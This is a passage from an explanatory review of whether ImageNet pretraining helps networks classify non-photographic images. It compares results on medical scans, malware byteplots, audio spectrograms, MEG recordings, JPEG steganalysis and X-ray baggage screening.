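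However, the experiments don't measure the value of pretraining itself, because even the standard network started from ImageNet weights. A large randomly initialised network might have achieved some of the same improvement. Mustafa and colleagues found that after pretraining on more photographs, fine-tuning changed the deeper layers less, which may mean that the network reused more of those layers' features. They treat this as exploratory, and Raghu and colleagues' results also suggest caution, since large networks change less during training whatever their starting weights.

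### Photographs or medical images for pretraining

Recent comparisons use much larger models trained on photographs, especially Meta's DINOv3 family, which learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled photographs. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares DINOv3's frozen features with those of models pretrained on medical images. The table gives the AUCs.

| Task | DINOv3 | Medically pretrained model |
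|---|---|---|
| Fourteen conditions in chest X-rays | 78.7% | 77.7% (BiomedCLIP) |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 87.1% | 88.3% (BiomedCLIP) |
| Eighteen conditions in CT scans | 79.8% | 73.1% (CT-CLIP) |
| Tumours in lymph-node tissue | 84.0% | 96.5% (UNI) |

DINOv3 was competitive on X-rays and clearly ahead of CT-CLIP on CT scans, although CT-CLIP had trained on only about 50,000 scans. On tissue images, DINOv3 was far behind the specialised model and no better than an ImageNet ResNet50, at 84.2%. It also did very badly at tracing neurons in electron microscope images.

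Liu and colleagues suggest that features learned from photographs lack the fine textural detail that images of tissue and neurons require. If they are right, these features fail where local texture matters most, contrary to what the argument from texture predicts. But they kept DINOv3 frozen in their tests, so the results don't show that its weights would be a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

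Pretraining on medical images doesn't always give the best results, even on the same kind of image. In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared two frozen DINOv3 models, one trained on photographs and one on 493 million satellite images, with two versions of RETFound, a model trained on retinal images. All four had the same architecture. The researchers trained a small additional layer to mark blood vessels or damaged areas and scored the overlap with experts' markings, with 100 as a perfect match.

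On retina photographs with signs of diabetic disease, the model pretrained on satellite images scored 48.0, the one pretrained on ordinary photographs 45.7, and the two RETFound versions 43.2 and 42.4. The satellite model also beat the photograph model at marking bleeding in wide-angle retina images (42.5 against 37.3). Budimir and colleagues think this is because rivers and roads resemble blood vessels, which would mean that features were reused between very different subjects. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that resemblance, since the two image collections differ in many other ways.

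The order reversed for grading swelling in OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. RETFound was 88.9% accurate, the photograph model 86.2% and the satellite model 83.9%. No single pretraining collection was best for every kind of eye image.

RETFound was also trained partly on photographs. Its first version learned from 1.4 million of them before 1.6 million retinal images, and the version that scored 42.4 started from the weights DINOv3 had learned from photographs. Further training on retinal images therefore made that model worse at marking disease than the one it started from. Budimir and colleagues suggest that it lost detail because its retinal training lacked DINOv3's final high-resolution stage.

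Fine-tuned models give mixed results too. In *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model* (2025), DINOv2 beat RETFound at detecting diabetic eye disease and glaucoma, but RETFound was better at predicting heart failure, heart attacks and strokes from retinal images. *MedDINOv3* (2025) gives DINOv3 further medical pretraining and tests it on outlining organs. It reports scores 2.6 and 5.5 points above nnU-Net, a long-established medical system, on two datasets. It also changes the architecture, so the comparison can't show how much the pretraining contributed.

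Image size can decide which pretrained weights are best. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on seven collections totalling 816,183 chest X-rays. In adults, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2 at 224 by 224 pixels, but it was usually better at 512 by 512, with the largest gains on small or sharply bounded abnormalities. It brought no significant benefit on the one collection of children's X-rays. A frozen DINOv3 model with seven billion weights did worse than fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million. Malware studies that shrink every file to 224 by 224 pixels and freeze the network could therefore underestimate modern pretrained weights.

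Budimir, Liu, Tayebi Arasteh and their colleagues did not also train their networks from random weights. Their results help in choosing between pretrained models, but they can't show how much of the gain from pretraining comes from feature reuse and how much from weight scaling.

### What a malware study would have to run

A malware study could separate the two causes by training one network on the same byteplots from four kinds of start:

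1. Ordinary random weights, with their own search for a learning rate and training length.
2. Random weights with the mean and variance of each ImageNet layer.
3. The full ImageNet weights.
4. ImageNet weights in the first few blocks and scale-only weights in the rest, for several cut-off points.

Abouelkhaire and colleagues compared the first and third on MalNet-Image Tiny and got macro-F1 scores of 0.6535 and 0.6656 without augmentation. If a scale-only start scored 0.6615, two-thirds of the gain would come from scale and the rest from the filters, whereas a score of 0.6535 would mean the whole gain came from the filters.

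Measuring the two parts of such a small gain separately takes even more repeated runs than detecting the gain. If scale and filters each contributed 0.6 points and repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, it would take about 14 runs with each type of initialization to distinguish either contribution from chance.

Batch normalisation needs to be tested separately from the filters. Raghu and colleagues compared three ways to set its starting values for medical images, and training was slowest when they copied the values from ImageNet. Byteplots, like medical images, have different pixel statistics from photographs, so a study that copies these values along with the filters could underestimate how much the filters help. Training on several fractions of the collection would show whether the filters help more when data are scarce, as long as the training set contains no near-copies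 of the test files.

Neyshabur and colleagues' shuffling test would suit byteplots. Shuffling a file's bytes before drawing the image destroys every pattern but preserves how often each byte value occurs. Agrawal and colleagues reached 69.1% accuracy from those frequencies alone, so the task would still be learnable without texture. If ImageNet weights gave the same advantage on shuffled files, that advantage could not come from texture filters.

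A gain from the filters would still not prove that they detect texture, because they could also respond to section edges or layout. Initializing the first layer with Gabor filters, which are computed from a formula, would show how much of the gain is possible with simple stripe and edge detectors.

No published malware study appears to have run the scale-only test. The studies with a matched random start, by Vhito and colleagues and Abouelkhaire and colleagues, compared it only with full ImageNet weights. Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa's freezing experiments came closest to a layer-by-layer test, but every layer started from ImageNet weights.

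## Sound and brain recordings drawn as images

Researchers often draw sounds as images and classify them with ImageNet networks. They have compared pretrained and randomly initialized networks more thoroughly on these images than on byteplots, and have usually found larger gains from pretraining.

### How a sound becomes a picture

The picture is a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment. Software usually makes one in five steps:

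1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new window every 10 milliseconds.
2. Measure the energy at each frequency within each window.
3. Add up the energy in 128 frequency bands. On the usual "mel" scale, the bands are narrow for low notes and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing.
4. Take the logarithm, so that quiet sounds stay visible beside loud ones.
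5. Draw each window as a column of pixels.

A ten-second audio clip becomes a picture about 1,000 pixels wide and 128 high. A steady whistle appears as a horizontal line, a click as a vertical line and a rising siren as a sloping line.

Both axes of a photograph measure space, and moving an object within the frame doesn't change what it is. In a spectrogram, moving a sound sideways changes only when it happens, but moving it up raises its pitch. *Masked Autoencoders that Listen* (2022) points out that a vertical shift can make a sound completely different to a listener.

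Parts of one sound can also lie far apart on a spectrogram. A note at 200 Hz has overtones at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, so a three-by-three filter cannot cover them all together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, give this as a reason not to process spectrograms exactly like photographs. Their first layer uses filters that span every frequency and move only along the time axis.

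### Three small sound collections

Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020), in *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, trained three standard image networks, starting each from ImageNet weights and from random weights. They used 2,000 environmental sounds in 50 classes (ESC-50), 8,732 city sounds in ten classes (UrbanSound8K) and 1,000 pieces of music in ten genres (GTZAN). They filled the three colour channels with spectrograms of the same recording, made with windows of 25, 50 and 100 milliseconds. Longer windows separate nearby frequencies better but blur the timing, so each channel adds information, whereas a byteplot puts the same image in all three.

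| Network | ESC-50, random start | ESC-50, ImageNet start | UrbanSound8K, random start | UrbanSound8K, ImageNet start | GTZAN, random start | GTZAN, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 72.5% | 91.2% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| ResNet | 67.4% | 90.7% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Inception | 64.5% | 87.3% | 75.2% | 84.4% | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Pretraining helped in all nine comparisons, by 19 to 23 points on ESC-50 and 9 to 12 on UrbanSound8K. The gains on GTZAN are weaker evidence because they amount to six or seven of its 200 validation clips. The randomly initialised networks trained for 450 epochs and the pretrained ones for 70, so a shorter training schedule does not explain the random networks' worse results.

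The ESC-50 gains still overstate how much pretraining on photographs helps. Palanisamy and colleagues used one learning rate for every network, which may have been a poor choice for the randomly initialised ones. *Masked Autoencoders that Listen* lists a network designed for sound, ERANN, that reached 89.2% on ESC-50 without pretraining, 17 points above the randomly initialised DenseNet and only two below the pretrained one.

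Palanisamy and colleagues also tested which of DenseNet's four blocks of layers matter on ESC-50. They copied ImageNet weights into the first few blocks, gave the others random weights and trained the whole network. Accuracy rose to about 90% once they copied the third block too, and copying the fourth added nothing. The first three blocks contain 66 of the 98 convolution layers in the paper's count. On retina photographs, by contrast, Raghu and colleagues got the largest single gain in training speed from copying the first layer.

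Freezing the first two pretrained blocks lowered performance by only two or three points, so their filters seem to suit spectrograms almost unchanged. Freezing the third block as well lowered it by nearly ten. The third block's weights were a useful starting point but needed to adapt to sound. The experiment did not test random weights scaled to match the pretrained ones, so the better scaling of pretrained weights could account for part of the gain from pretraining.

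Palanisamy and colleagues attribute the gain to shape rather than texture. Their heatmaps highlight the high-energy areas of a spectrogram, and the team suggests that the network traces the edges of these areas as it would trace an object's outline. Their explanation remains a guess, because Rietveldt's malware experiments showed that a heatmap can highlight an area the network does not need.

### From 20,000 clips to two million

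AudioSet is a much larger collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips, with 527 labels such as "speech" and "toothbrush". It includes a balanced subset of about 20,000 clips. One clip can have several labels, so researchers score networks by mean average precision.

To calculate average precision for one label, all test clips are ranked by the network's score for that label. For each clip that has the label, precision is the share of clips with the label among those ranked up to and including it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only two correct clips rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75, or 75 out of 100. The final score is the mean over all 527 labels.

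*PSLA* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) trained EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network, from ImageNet-pretrained weights and from random weights, with identical settings. *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) made the same comparison with the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a vision transformer adapted to spectrograms.

| Network | Training clips | Random start | ImageNet start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
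| EfficientNet-B2 | 20,000 | 15.7 | 23.9 | +8.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 2 million | 37.2 | 39.4 | +2.2 |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer | 20,000 | 14.8 | 34.7 | +19.9 |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer | 2 million | 36.6 | 45.9 | +9.3 |

With a hundred times as many clips, the gain from ImageNet pretraining fell by about three-quarters for the convolutional network and by half for the transformer. The gain also declined gradually in tests of EfficientNet-B2 with 100,000 to 500,000 clips. The transformer gained more than the convolutional network at both dataset sizes, as DeiT-S did on medical images.

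Faster training does not fully explain the gain on the small subset, because doubling the length of training raised the randomly initialised EfficientNet only to 16.9. The transformer's gain on the full collection is harder to interpret, because the model trained for just five epochs and Gong and colleagues do not describe a longer schedule for the randomly initialised version. Longer training might narrow the gap, as on COCO.

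EfficientNet's gain did not depend on first-layer filters learned from ImageNet. A spectrogram has one channel and a colour photograph has three, so Gong and colleagues replaced the first layer with a randomly initialised one and copied only the later layers. They suggest that the network had learned to recognise edges in photographs and reused this ability to detect sudden changes in sound. If so, much of the benefit must have come from the later layers.

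ImageNet pretraining still helped when augmentation and other training improvements were all in use. Removing the ImageNet weights lowered the score from 32.8 to 23.8 on the small subset and from 45.2 to 43.0 on the full set. On FSD50K, a separate collection with about 37,000 training clips, it lowered the score from 56.7 to 45.2. Differences between random seeds were around 0.1 points on AudioSet, far too small to explain these losses.

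The transformer also reused some of what it had learned about position. Vision transformers add a set of numbers to each patch to record its place in the image, and Gong and colleagues stretched and cropped ImageNet's square grid of these numbers to fit a long spectrogram. Replacing them with random numbers lowered the score on the small subset from 34.7 to 30.5 but kept most of the gain from pretraining, so the pretrained layers helped even without the position information learned from photographs.

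Using ImageNet weights also limits the choice of patch shape. In transformers trained from random weights, patches two columns wide and 128 rows high scored 15.4, while square patches of the same area scored 14.3. Square patches with ImageNet weights scored 33.6. No ImageNet weights existed for the tall patches, so the team kept square patches, which suit photographs.

### Pretraining on sound instead

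These experiments were done when ImageNet pretraining was one of the best starting points for audio networks. In 2022, *Masked Autoencoders that Listen* introduced Audio-MAE, a transformer that trains without labels by filling in hidden parts of spectrograms. The paper compares this method with ImageNet pretraining and with both combined. After this pretraining, all the networks in the table trained on labelled AudioSet clips.

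| Pretraining | 20,000 labelled clips | 2 million labelled clips |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet sounds | 37.1 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet photographs, without labels | 32.1 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet photographs, with labels | 32.5 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet without labels, then AudioSet sounds | 36.9 | 47.1 |
| ImageNet with labels, then AudioSet sounds | 36.2 | 46.9 |

Pretraining on sound worked better than pretraining on photographs, by about five points when labelled clips were scarce. Pretraining on photographs and then on sound was slightly worse than pretraining on sound alone, by 0.9 points in one comparison and 0.2 in others. Repeated runs of Audio-MAE differed by about 0.1 points, so the 0.9-point loss is probably real, but the 0.2-point losses are less certain.

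*Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (2022) reports the opposite result for a similar method. ImageNet weights always helped, although the benefit shrank to 1.0 point on the full AudioSet. Pretraining on photographs may have helped this network more because it learns from video as well as sound.

By 2026, the leading audio networks learned mostly from sound. *AudioFM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its network with seven others, all eight of them pretrained on AudioSet without labels. AudioFM scores 42.3 with the small labelled subset and 50.2 with the large one, compared with 34.7 and 45.9 for the ImageNet-pretrained transformer of 2021. The two networks also differ in training method, so pretraining on sound instead of photographs may not explain the whole gap. *DINO-A* (2026) adapts a training method designed for photographs to sounds from FSD50K.

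Photographs still influence some of these systems indirectly. In *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (2026), Han, Zhou and colleagues describe learning from random weights as slow. They speed it up by training their network to match the features of an existing audio model. The models they name include the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, whose own training started from ImageNet-pretrained weights. The music detector in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) is a fine-tuned version of PaSST, which Han and colleagues list as pretrained on ImageNet.

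Others still start directly from image weights. *Robust Bioacoustic Detection via Richly Labelled Synthetic Soundscape Augmentation* (2025) uses an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet on wildlife recordings. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues built one network for images, video and sound from weights trained on captioned images. Given a text description, it ranked the right clip first 42.2% of the time on a standard test, slightly more often than the best sound-only model in their comparison (41.7%). They did not train a version from random weights for comparison, so this result does not show that the image weights helped with sound.

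### Animal sounds

A recent comparison of both starts gives less favourable results than the 2020 and 2021 experiments. In *No Free Lunch from Audio Pretraining in Bioacoustics*, Chen and Yang (2025) trained three sizes of ResNet on ten collections of animal sounds, choosing among the same three learning rates for both starts. They then grouped the recordings by the networks' features and measured how well the groups matched the true classes, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

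| Network | Average score, random start | Average score, ImageNet start | Collections where ImageNet start scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.508 | 0.516 | 5 of 10 |
| ResNet50 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 7 of 10 |
| ResNet152 | 0.455 | 0.565 | 8 of 10 |

The smallest network gained almost nothing from pretraining on average, and the largest gained the most. When trained from random weights, larger networks did worse than small ones, which suggests that pretraining mainly prevented the problems of training a big network on limited data. However, the scores measure how neatly a network's features group, and a network can classify accurately even when the groups are untidy. Raghu and colleagues found a similar effect of network size on 5,000 retina photographs.

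ImageNet features were of little use without fine-tuning. Those of a frozen ResNet152 averaged 0.124, barely above the 0.088 of an untrained one.

Whether sound or photographs were the better source for pretraining depended on the collection. Models pretrained on sound and then fine-tuned did best on all five collections in which each recording had one label. The other five collections required finding calls in long recordings, and the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 did best on three of them. Chen and Yang attribute this to its better separation of calls from background noise.

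### Imagined speech

Brain recordings are even less like photographs than sounds are. In *Transfer Learning from ImageNet for MEG-Based Decoding of Imagined Speech*, Jhilal, Martin and Giraud (2026) asked 21 people to read sentences silently and then imagine saying them. They recorded the participants' brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's weak magnetic fields from outside the head.

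The scanner had 248 sensors, and each sensor's signal gave a picture of time against frequency, much like a spectrogram. The team combined the 248 pictures into three by taking weighted sums, and used the three as the red, green and blue channels of one image. In some experiments the network learned the weights, and in others they came from principal component analysis, a fixed statistical method.

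The cleanest comparison uses the fixed method and trains every layer of a ResNet-18, so the two versions receive the same images and differ only in their starting weights. The table gives balanced accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Same people, random start | Same people, ImageNet start | Unseen people, random start | Unseen people, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined speech or silence | 77.6 ± 3.0% | 85.1 ± 2.8% | 66.0 ± 2.0% | 72.2 ± 1.8% |
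| Imagined speech or silent reading | 68.0 ± 2.9% | 75.1 ± 2.5% | 60.7 ± 2.1% | 66.7 ± 1.9% |
| Which of three vowels | 49.2 ± 2.0% | 55.8 ± 1.8% | 42.3 ± 1.3% | 47.1 ± 1.1% |

Starting from ImageNet weights raised accuracy at telling imagined speech from silence by 7.5 points. In that test, recordings from the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, although the team kept all recordings from each trial in the same set. In the harder test, the team left out one person at a time and trained on the other 20. Accuracy was much lower with or without pretraining, but pretraining still added 6.2 points.

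The intervals for the two starts do not overlap in any of the six comparisons, though they may be somewhat too narrow because the repeated tests shared most of their training data. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks and 33% on the vowels, so even the pretrained network identified vowels poorly in people who were not in its training data.

The randomly initialised network may have been a weak baseline. It did slightly better on the first task when Jhilal and colleagues froze its early layers at their random values (78.9%) than when they trained all of it (77.6%). Training more layers should not hurt unless the network overfits or the training settings suit it badly. They trained every network for 30 epochs and did not give the randomly initialised one a longer schedule.

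A four-layer network without pretraining, which used the learned way of combining sensors, scored 81.4% on the same people and 72.0% on unseen ones. The best pretrained ResNet-18, which combined sensors in the same way and kept its early layers frozen, scored 90.4% and 77.5%. Its 5.5-point lead on unseen people is a more realistic estimate of what a researcher would gain by choosing it, but the two networks also differ in depth.

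### How a byteplot differs from a spectrogram

Pretraining added 11.5 points on FSD50K, which has 37,000 sounds, but only 1.2 and 1.7 points in the two controlled comparisons on MalNet-Image Tiny, which has 61,000 training images. The two datasets use different metrics, so the gains are not directly comparable. Even so, the amount of data alone does not easily explain such a large difference, but the geometry of the images might.

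Brightness in a spectrogram measures energy, so two similar greys represent similar amounts of sound. When a program's bytes are drawn as pixels, similar greys can have opposite meanings, because many bytes are codes rather than quantities. In x86 machine code, for example, 0x74 means "jump if two values are equal" and 0x75 means "jump if they are not". Their pixels differ by only one of 256 shades, and an edge filter would hardly respond to the difference.

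Resizing makes the problem worse. Averaging two neighbouring pixels in a spectrogram gives a reasonable estimate of the sound between them. But in an image of a program, averaging the bytes 0x74 (116) and 0xC3 (195), the instruction to return from a function, gives about 156, which is the code for an unrelated instruction. Some bytes in a program do measure something, such as the brightness of an icon's pixels, so averaging them can be reasonable.

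Neighbouring pixels also have different meanings in spectrograms and byteplots. In a spectrogram, the pixel to the right shows the next moment and the pixel above shows the next frequency band, and sounds often extend in both directions. A filter for sloping edges can therefore detect a rising note. In a byteplot, the same filter may respond to a stripe whose slope results only from the choice of row width.

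In photographs, as in spectrograms, similar greys mean similar amounts of what is being measured, in this case light, and neighbouring pixels in every direction tend to belong together. Filters learned from photographs may therefore suit spectrograms better than byteplots, which is one possible explanation for the different gains. However, the controlled malware comparisons used a ResNet-18, the network that gained least on animal sounds, although it gained several points on brain recordings. The studies also differ in the quality of their labels and in how the randomly initialised networks were tuned.

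An experiment on sound could test the explanation. Shuffling the frequency rows in the same way in every spectrogram would keep all the information but make vertical neighbours arbitrary. Giving each brightness level its own arbitrary code would also keep the information but make the order of pixel values arbitrary. If either change reduced the gain from ImageNet weights, while a randomly initialised network could still learn the task, geometry would be a likely reason why pretraining helps less with malware.

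## Hidden messages and X-ray baggage

Whether an image looks like a photograph can be a poor guide to what a network has to find in it. Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in pictures, uses ordinary photographs, but the network has to detect pixel changes too faint to see. Airport baggage scans look very different from photographs, yet they show guns, knives and laptops with recognisable outlines.

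### Hiding a message in a photograph

A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. For each block it stores 64 whole numbers, called coefficients, which give the strengths of 64 wave patterns that add up to the block. To hide a message, software changes some coefficients by one. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network to Detect J-UNIWARD* (2017) explains that each change affects every pixel in its block. Modern hiding methods make most of their changes in busy parts of the picture and few in smooth areas such as clear sky.

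*JPEG Steganalysis Based on DenseNet* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2017) contrasts steganalysis with ordinary image recognition, because the signal is very weak compared with the visible content. Early steganalysis networks therefore often began with fixed filters that subtract neighbouring pixels from each other, which removes most of the picture and leaves the noise.

### ImageNet networks against a purpose-built detector

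*ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned several ImageNet networks on ALASKA II, a competition collection of 75,000 photographs and three altered copies of each. It compared them with SRNet, a network designed for steganalysis and trained from random weights. The score, wAUC, measures how well a detector separates altered photographs from untouched ones, with extra weight on performance at low false-alarm rates. A perfect detector scores 1.

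SRNet's usual training puts each photograph in the same batch as its altered copy, which helps the network start learning but seems to upset batch normalisation. SRNet scored 0.893 with this training and 0.923 after further training without the pairing. The five best pretrained networks scored between 0.932 and 0.939. Dropping the pairing raised SRNet's score by 2.9 points, more than the best pretrained network's remaining lead of 1.6 points.

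The result was less favourable on ALASKA I, an older collection with twice as many photographs at each compression setting. The error rates in the table are the average of the missed-message and false-alarm rates at the best threshold, so guessing gives 50%.

| Hiding method | SRNet, random start | Pretrained EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| EBS | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| UED | 5.0% | 5.5% |
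| nsF5 | 11.5% | 14.0% |

Yousfi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks do well because they were trained on varied content. The changes that hide a message depend on the surrounding content, so a detector benefits from having learned how much noise is typical of grass or skin. The comparison can't test this idea, because SRNet and the ImageNet networks differ in design as well as in starting weights.

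### The same detector from different starts

Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich (2021), in *How to Pretrain for Steganalysis*, ran the missing control by training SRNet from three starting points: random weights, weights pretrained to recognise objects in ImageNet, and weights pretrained to detect hidden messages in ImageNet photographs. The target task used greyscale photographs from two standard collections. The table again gives error rates.

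| Hiding method | Random start | Pretrained on objects | Pretrained on hidden messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD, JPEG quality 75 | 7.5% | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| J-UNIWARD, JPEG quality 95 | 19.0% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| J-UNIWARD, half-length message, quality 75 | 20.8% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| J-UNIWARD, half-length message, quality 95 | 34.3% | 36.8% | 32.9% |
| SI-UNIWARD, quality 75 | 19.7% | 20.5% | 17.5% |
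| SI-UNIWARD, quality 95 | 26.4% | 26.8% | 23.3% |
| MiPOD, uncompressed | 15.5% | 18.4% | 14.0% |
| HILL, uncompressed | 15.1% | 16.8% | 13.0% |

Pretraining on objects gave a higher error rate than a random start in seven of the eight tests. Pretraining on hidden messages gave the lowest error rate in all eight, even for uncompressed pictures, though this pretraining used only JPEG files. Both kinds of pretraining used ImageNet photographs, so training on many photographs does not by itself explain the benefit.

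Object pretraining also resized the photographs, which blends neighbouring pixels and alters their noise. For message pretraining, the researchers cropped the photographs without resizing them, so part of the difference may come from how the images were prepared. Pretraining on a task that depends on fine detail does not always help, though. When the same team pretrained SRNet to predict a photograph's compression settings, it did worse than a network starting from random weights in all eight tests.

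The randomly initialised SRNet trained for 400 epochs on the target task and the pretrained versions for only 100 or 200, so the version pretrained on objects might have caught up with more training. Its clearer advantage was that in some tests it could learn without the batch rule that the randomly initialised network needed.

ImageNet weights may be more important for EfficientNet than for SRNet. Butora and colleagues could not train EfficientNet's smallest version, B0, on the hidden-message pretraining task from random weights, but could from ImageNet weights. SRNet scored 0.921 on ALASKA II after object pretraining, about the same as the 0.923 it had reached from a random start in the 2020 experiments. The EfficientNets may therefore have led in those experiments more because of their design than because of what they learned from photographs, even if they needed pretrained weights to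 start learning.

*Is ImageNet21k a Better Dataset for Transfer Learning in Steganalysis?*, an informal Weights & Biases report on a large EfficientNet, found that pretraining on about ten times as many photographs improved results by less than 1%. Pretraining on hidden messages was clearly better than pretraining on either photograph collection.

### Why early downsampling hides the signal

Most image networks shrink the picture in their first layers. With a stride of two, a layer applies its filters at every second pixel across and down, so a 512 by 512 picture becomes a 256 by 256 map. Standard ResNets then halve the map again by keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood. This saves a lot of computation and does little harm when the task is to recognise an object such as an elephant, which is usually still recognisable at a quarter of the width and height.

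A hidden message is easier to lose because averaging neighboring pixels can cancel its changes. For example, if the message raises one pixel from 100 to 101 and lowers the next from 100 to 99, their average is still 100, so a layer that averages them erases the change. A filter that subtracts the second pixel from the first preserves the change, giving 2 instead of 0.

Yousfi and colleagues tested this in 2020 with MixNet-S, a small ImageNet network. It scored 0.921 with its usual stride of two and 0.935 with a stride of one. When they kept the stride of one but averaged neighbouring outputs to halve the map, the score fell to 0.845. The averaged map was the same size as the original network's, so the extra loss came from the averaging.

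The follow-up, *Improving EfficientNet for JPEG Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, 2021), removed the first downsampling steps from larger networks. EfficientNet-B4's score rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the score of SE-ResNet18, a variant of the 18-layer ResNet, rose from 0.877 to 0.942. The number of weights stays the same, so the pretrained weights still fit, but computation grew fourfold for EfficientNet-B4 and fifteenfold for SE-ResNet18.

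Someone who tested only the unmodified SE-ResNet18 would probably have concluded that ImageNet networks are poor at steganalysis. Many of the malware experiments also use ResNets, and resizing a byteplot can remove fine detail before the image reaches the first layer.

The follow-up also offers a better explanation for EfficientNet's weaker results on some collections. The 2020 paper had suggested that pretraining matters less when there are more training images. In 2021 the team instead shrank the ALASKA II photographs heavily, as the makers of the older BOSSbase collection had done with theirs. Shrinking a photograph packs more detail into each pixel, which makes the noise harder to separate from the content. The table gives wAUC for one hiding method, J-MiPOD.

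| Photographs | SRNet, random start | EfficientNet-B4, pretrained | EfficientNet-B4, first downsampling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALASKA II | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.959 |
| BOSSbase and BOWS2 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.983 |
| ALASKA II, shrunk like BOSSbase | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.930 |

The unmodified EfficientNet did worse than SRNet on strongly shrunk photographs, but removing its first downsampling step put it ahead again. The amount of training data can't explain the difference between the first and last rows, because both use the same photographs. The length of the hidden messages also changed, but the messages were the same for SRNet.

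A modification that needs less computation adds a few randomly initialized, full-resolution layers near the start of the network. It raised EfficientNet-B0's score from 0.926 to 0.933. Pretraining the modified network on ImageNet, added layers included, gave 0.934, so those layers gained almost nothing from photographs. They could learn to pick out the noise from the steganalysis images alone, while the later layers started from filters for visible content. Gong and colleagues' audio network similarly kept much of its gain from pretraining after they replaced its first layer's weights with random ones.

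### How baggage scans get their colours

A camera records light from surfaces, so a nearer object hides whatever is behind it. A baggage scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures how much comes out the other side:

I = I₀e^(−μx)

I₀ is the beam's intensity before it enters a material, I is its intensity after travelling x centimetres through the material, and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. When objects overlap, the fractions they let through multiply. If a laptop lets through half of the beam and a knife one-fifth, one-tenth reaches the detector where they overlap. The knife may still show through the laptop, but it looks darker than it would alone. Some scanners, including the one in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019), add a second view at right angles to the first.

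The colours in X-ray baggage scans are artificial. Akcay and Breckon (2020), in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, explain that modern scanners measure the bag at more than one X-ray energy. Materials absorb these energies in different proportions, so the scanner can estimate an effective atomic number for each point, which is higher for steel than for plastic. A lookup table then converts this number and the measured intensity into a colour, commonly orange for organic materials and blue for metals. The colour therefore shows what an object is made of, not its surface colour as in a photograph.

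### Freezing layers for guns and knives

Akçay, Kundegorski and colleagues introduced ImageNet networks to baggage screening in *Transfer Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification* (2016). They cut pieces out of scans and trained AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and three others, to decide whether each piece showed a gun. They compared eight versions, from fine-tuning every layer to freezing the first seven at their ImageNet weights. Their 2018 paper, *On Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Object Classification and Detection*, extended the freezing test to six classes: guns, gun parts, knives, ceramic knives, cameras and laptops.

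| Frozen layers of AlexNet | Guns found | False alarms | Accuracy on six classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 4.1% | 90.4% |
| First | 98.5% | 2.4% | 83.3% |
| First two | 96.3% | 2.2% | 84.4% |
| First three | 95.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% |
| First four | 98.2% | 4.7% | 82.3% |
| First five | 96.3% | 5.2% | 81.9% |
| First six | 94.5% | 3.7% | 72.2% |
| First seven | 95.2% | 4.2% | 70.1% |

AlexNet found 95% of the guns even when only its last layer was retrained. On the six-class task, however, freezing everything but the last layer lowered the score by 20 points. Freezing just the first layer lowered it by seven, even though Yosinski and colleagues found that layer to be among the most general. The artificial colours of the X-ray images may explain this drop, since colour filters tend to be in the first layer. The 2018 paper repeats the 2016 gun results unchanged, so it does not independently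 confirm them.

The errors suggest that AlexNet used both outline and material. It labelled 24% of gun parts as guns, which they partly resemble. It labelled only 10% of ordinary knives as ceramic and 6% of ceramic knives as ordinary, and the two types probably differ more in material than in outline. It also labelled some images of guns and knives overlapping a laptop as "laptop", with more than 96% confidence.

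ImageNet features also did better than hand-designed ones on X-ray baggage. A support vector machine on unchanged AlexNet features found 98.4% of guns, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The same kind of classifier found 83.0% of guns, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, when it used the best hand-designed features from an earlier paper. The comparison is not exact because the false-alarm rates differ, but a 15-point gap in guns found is large. Lokhande and colleagues got the opposite ranking on malware.

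### Random starts and explosives

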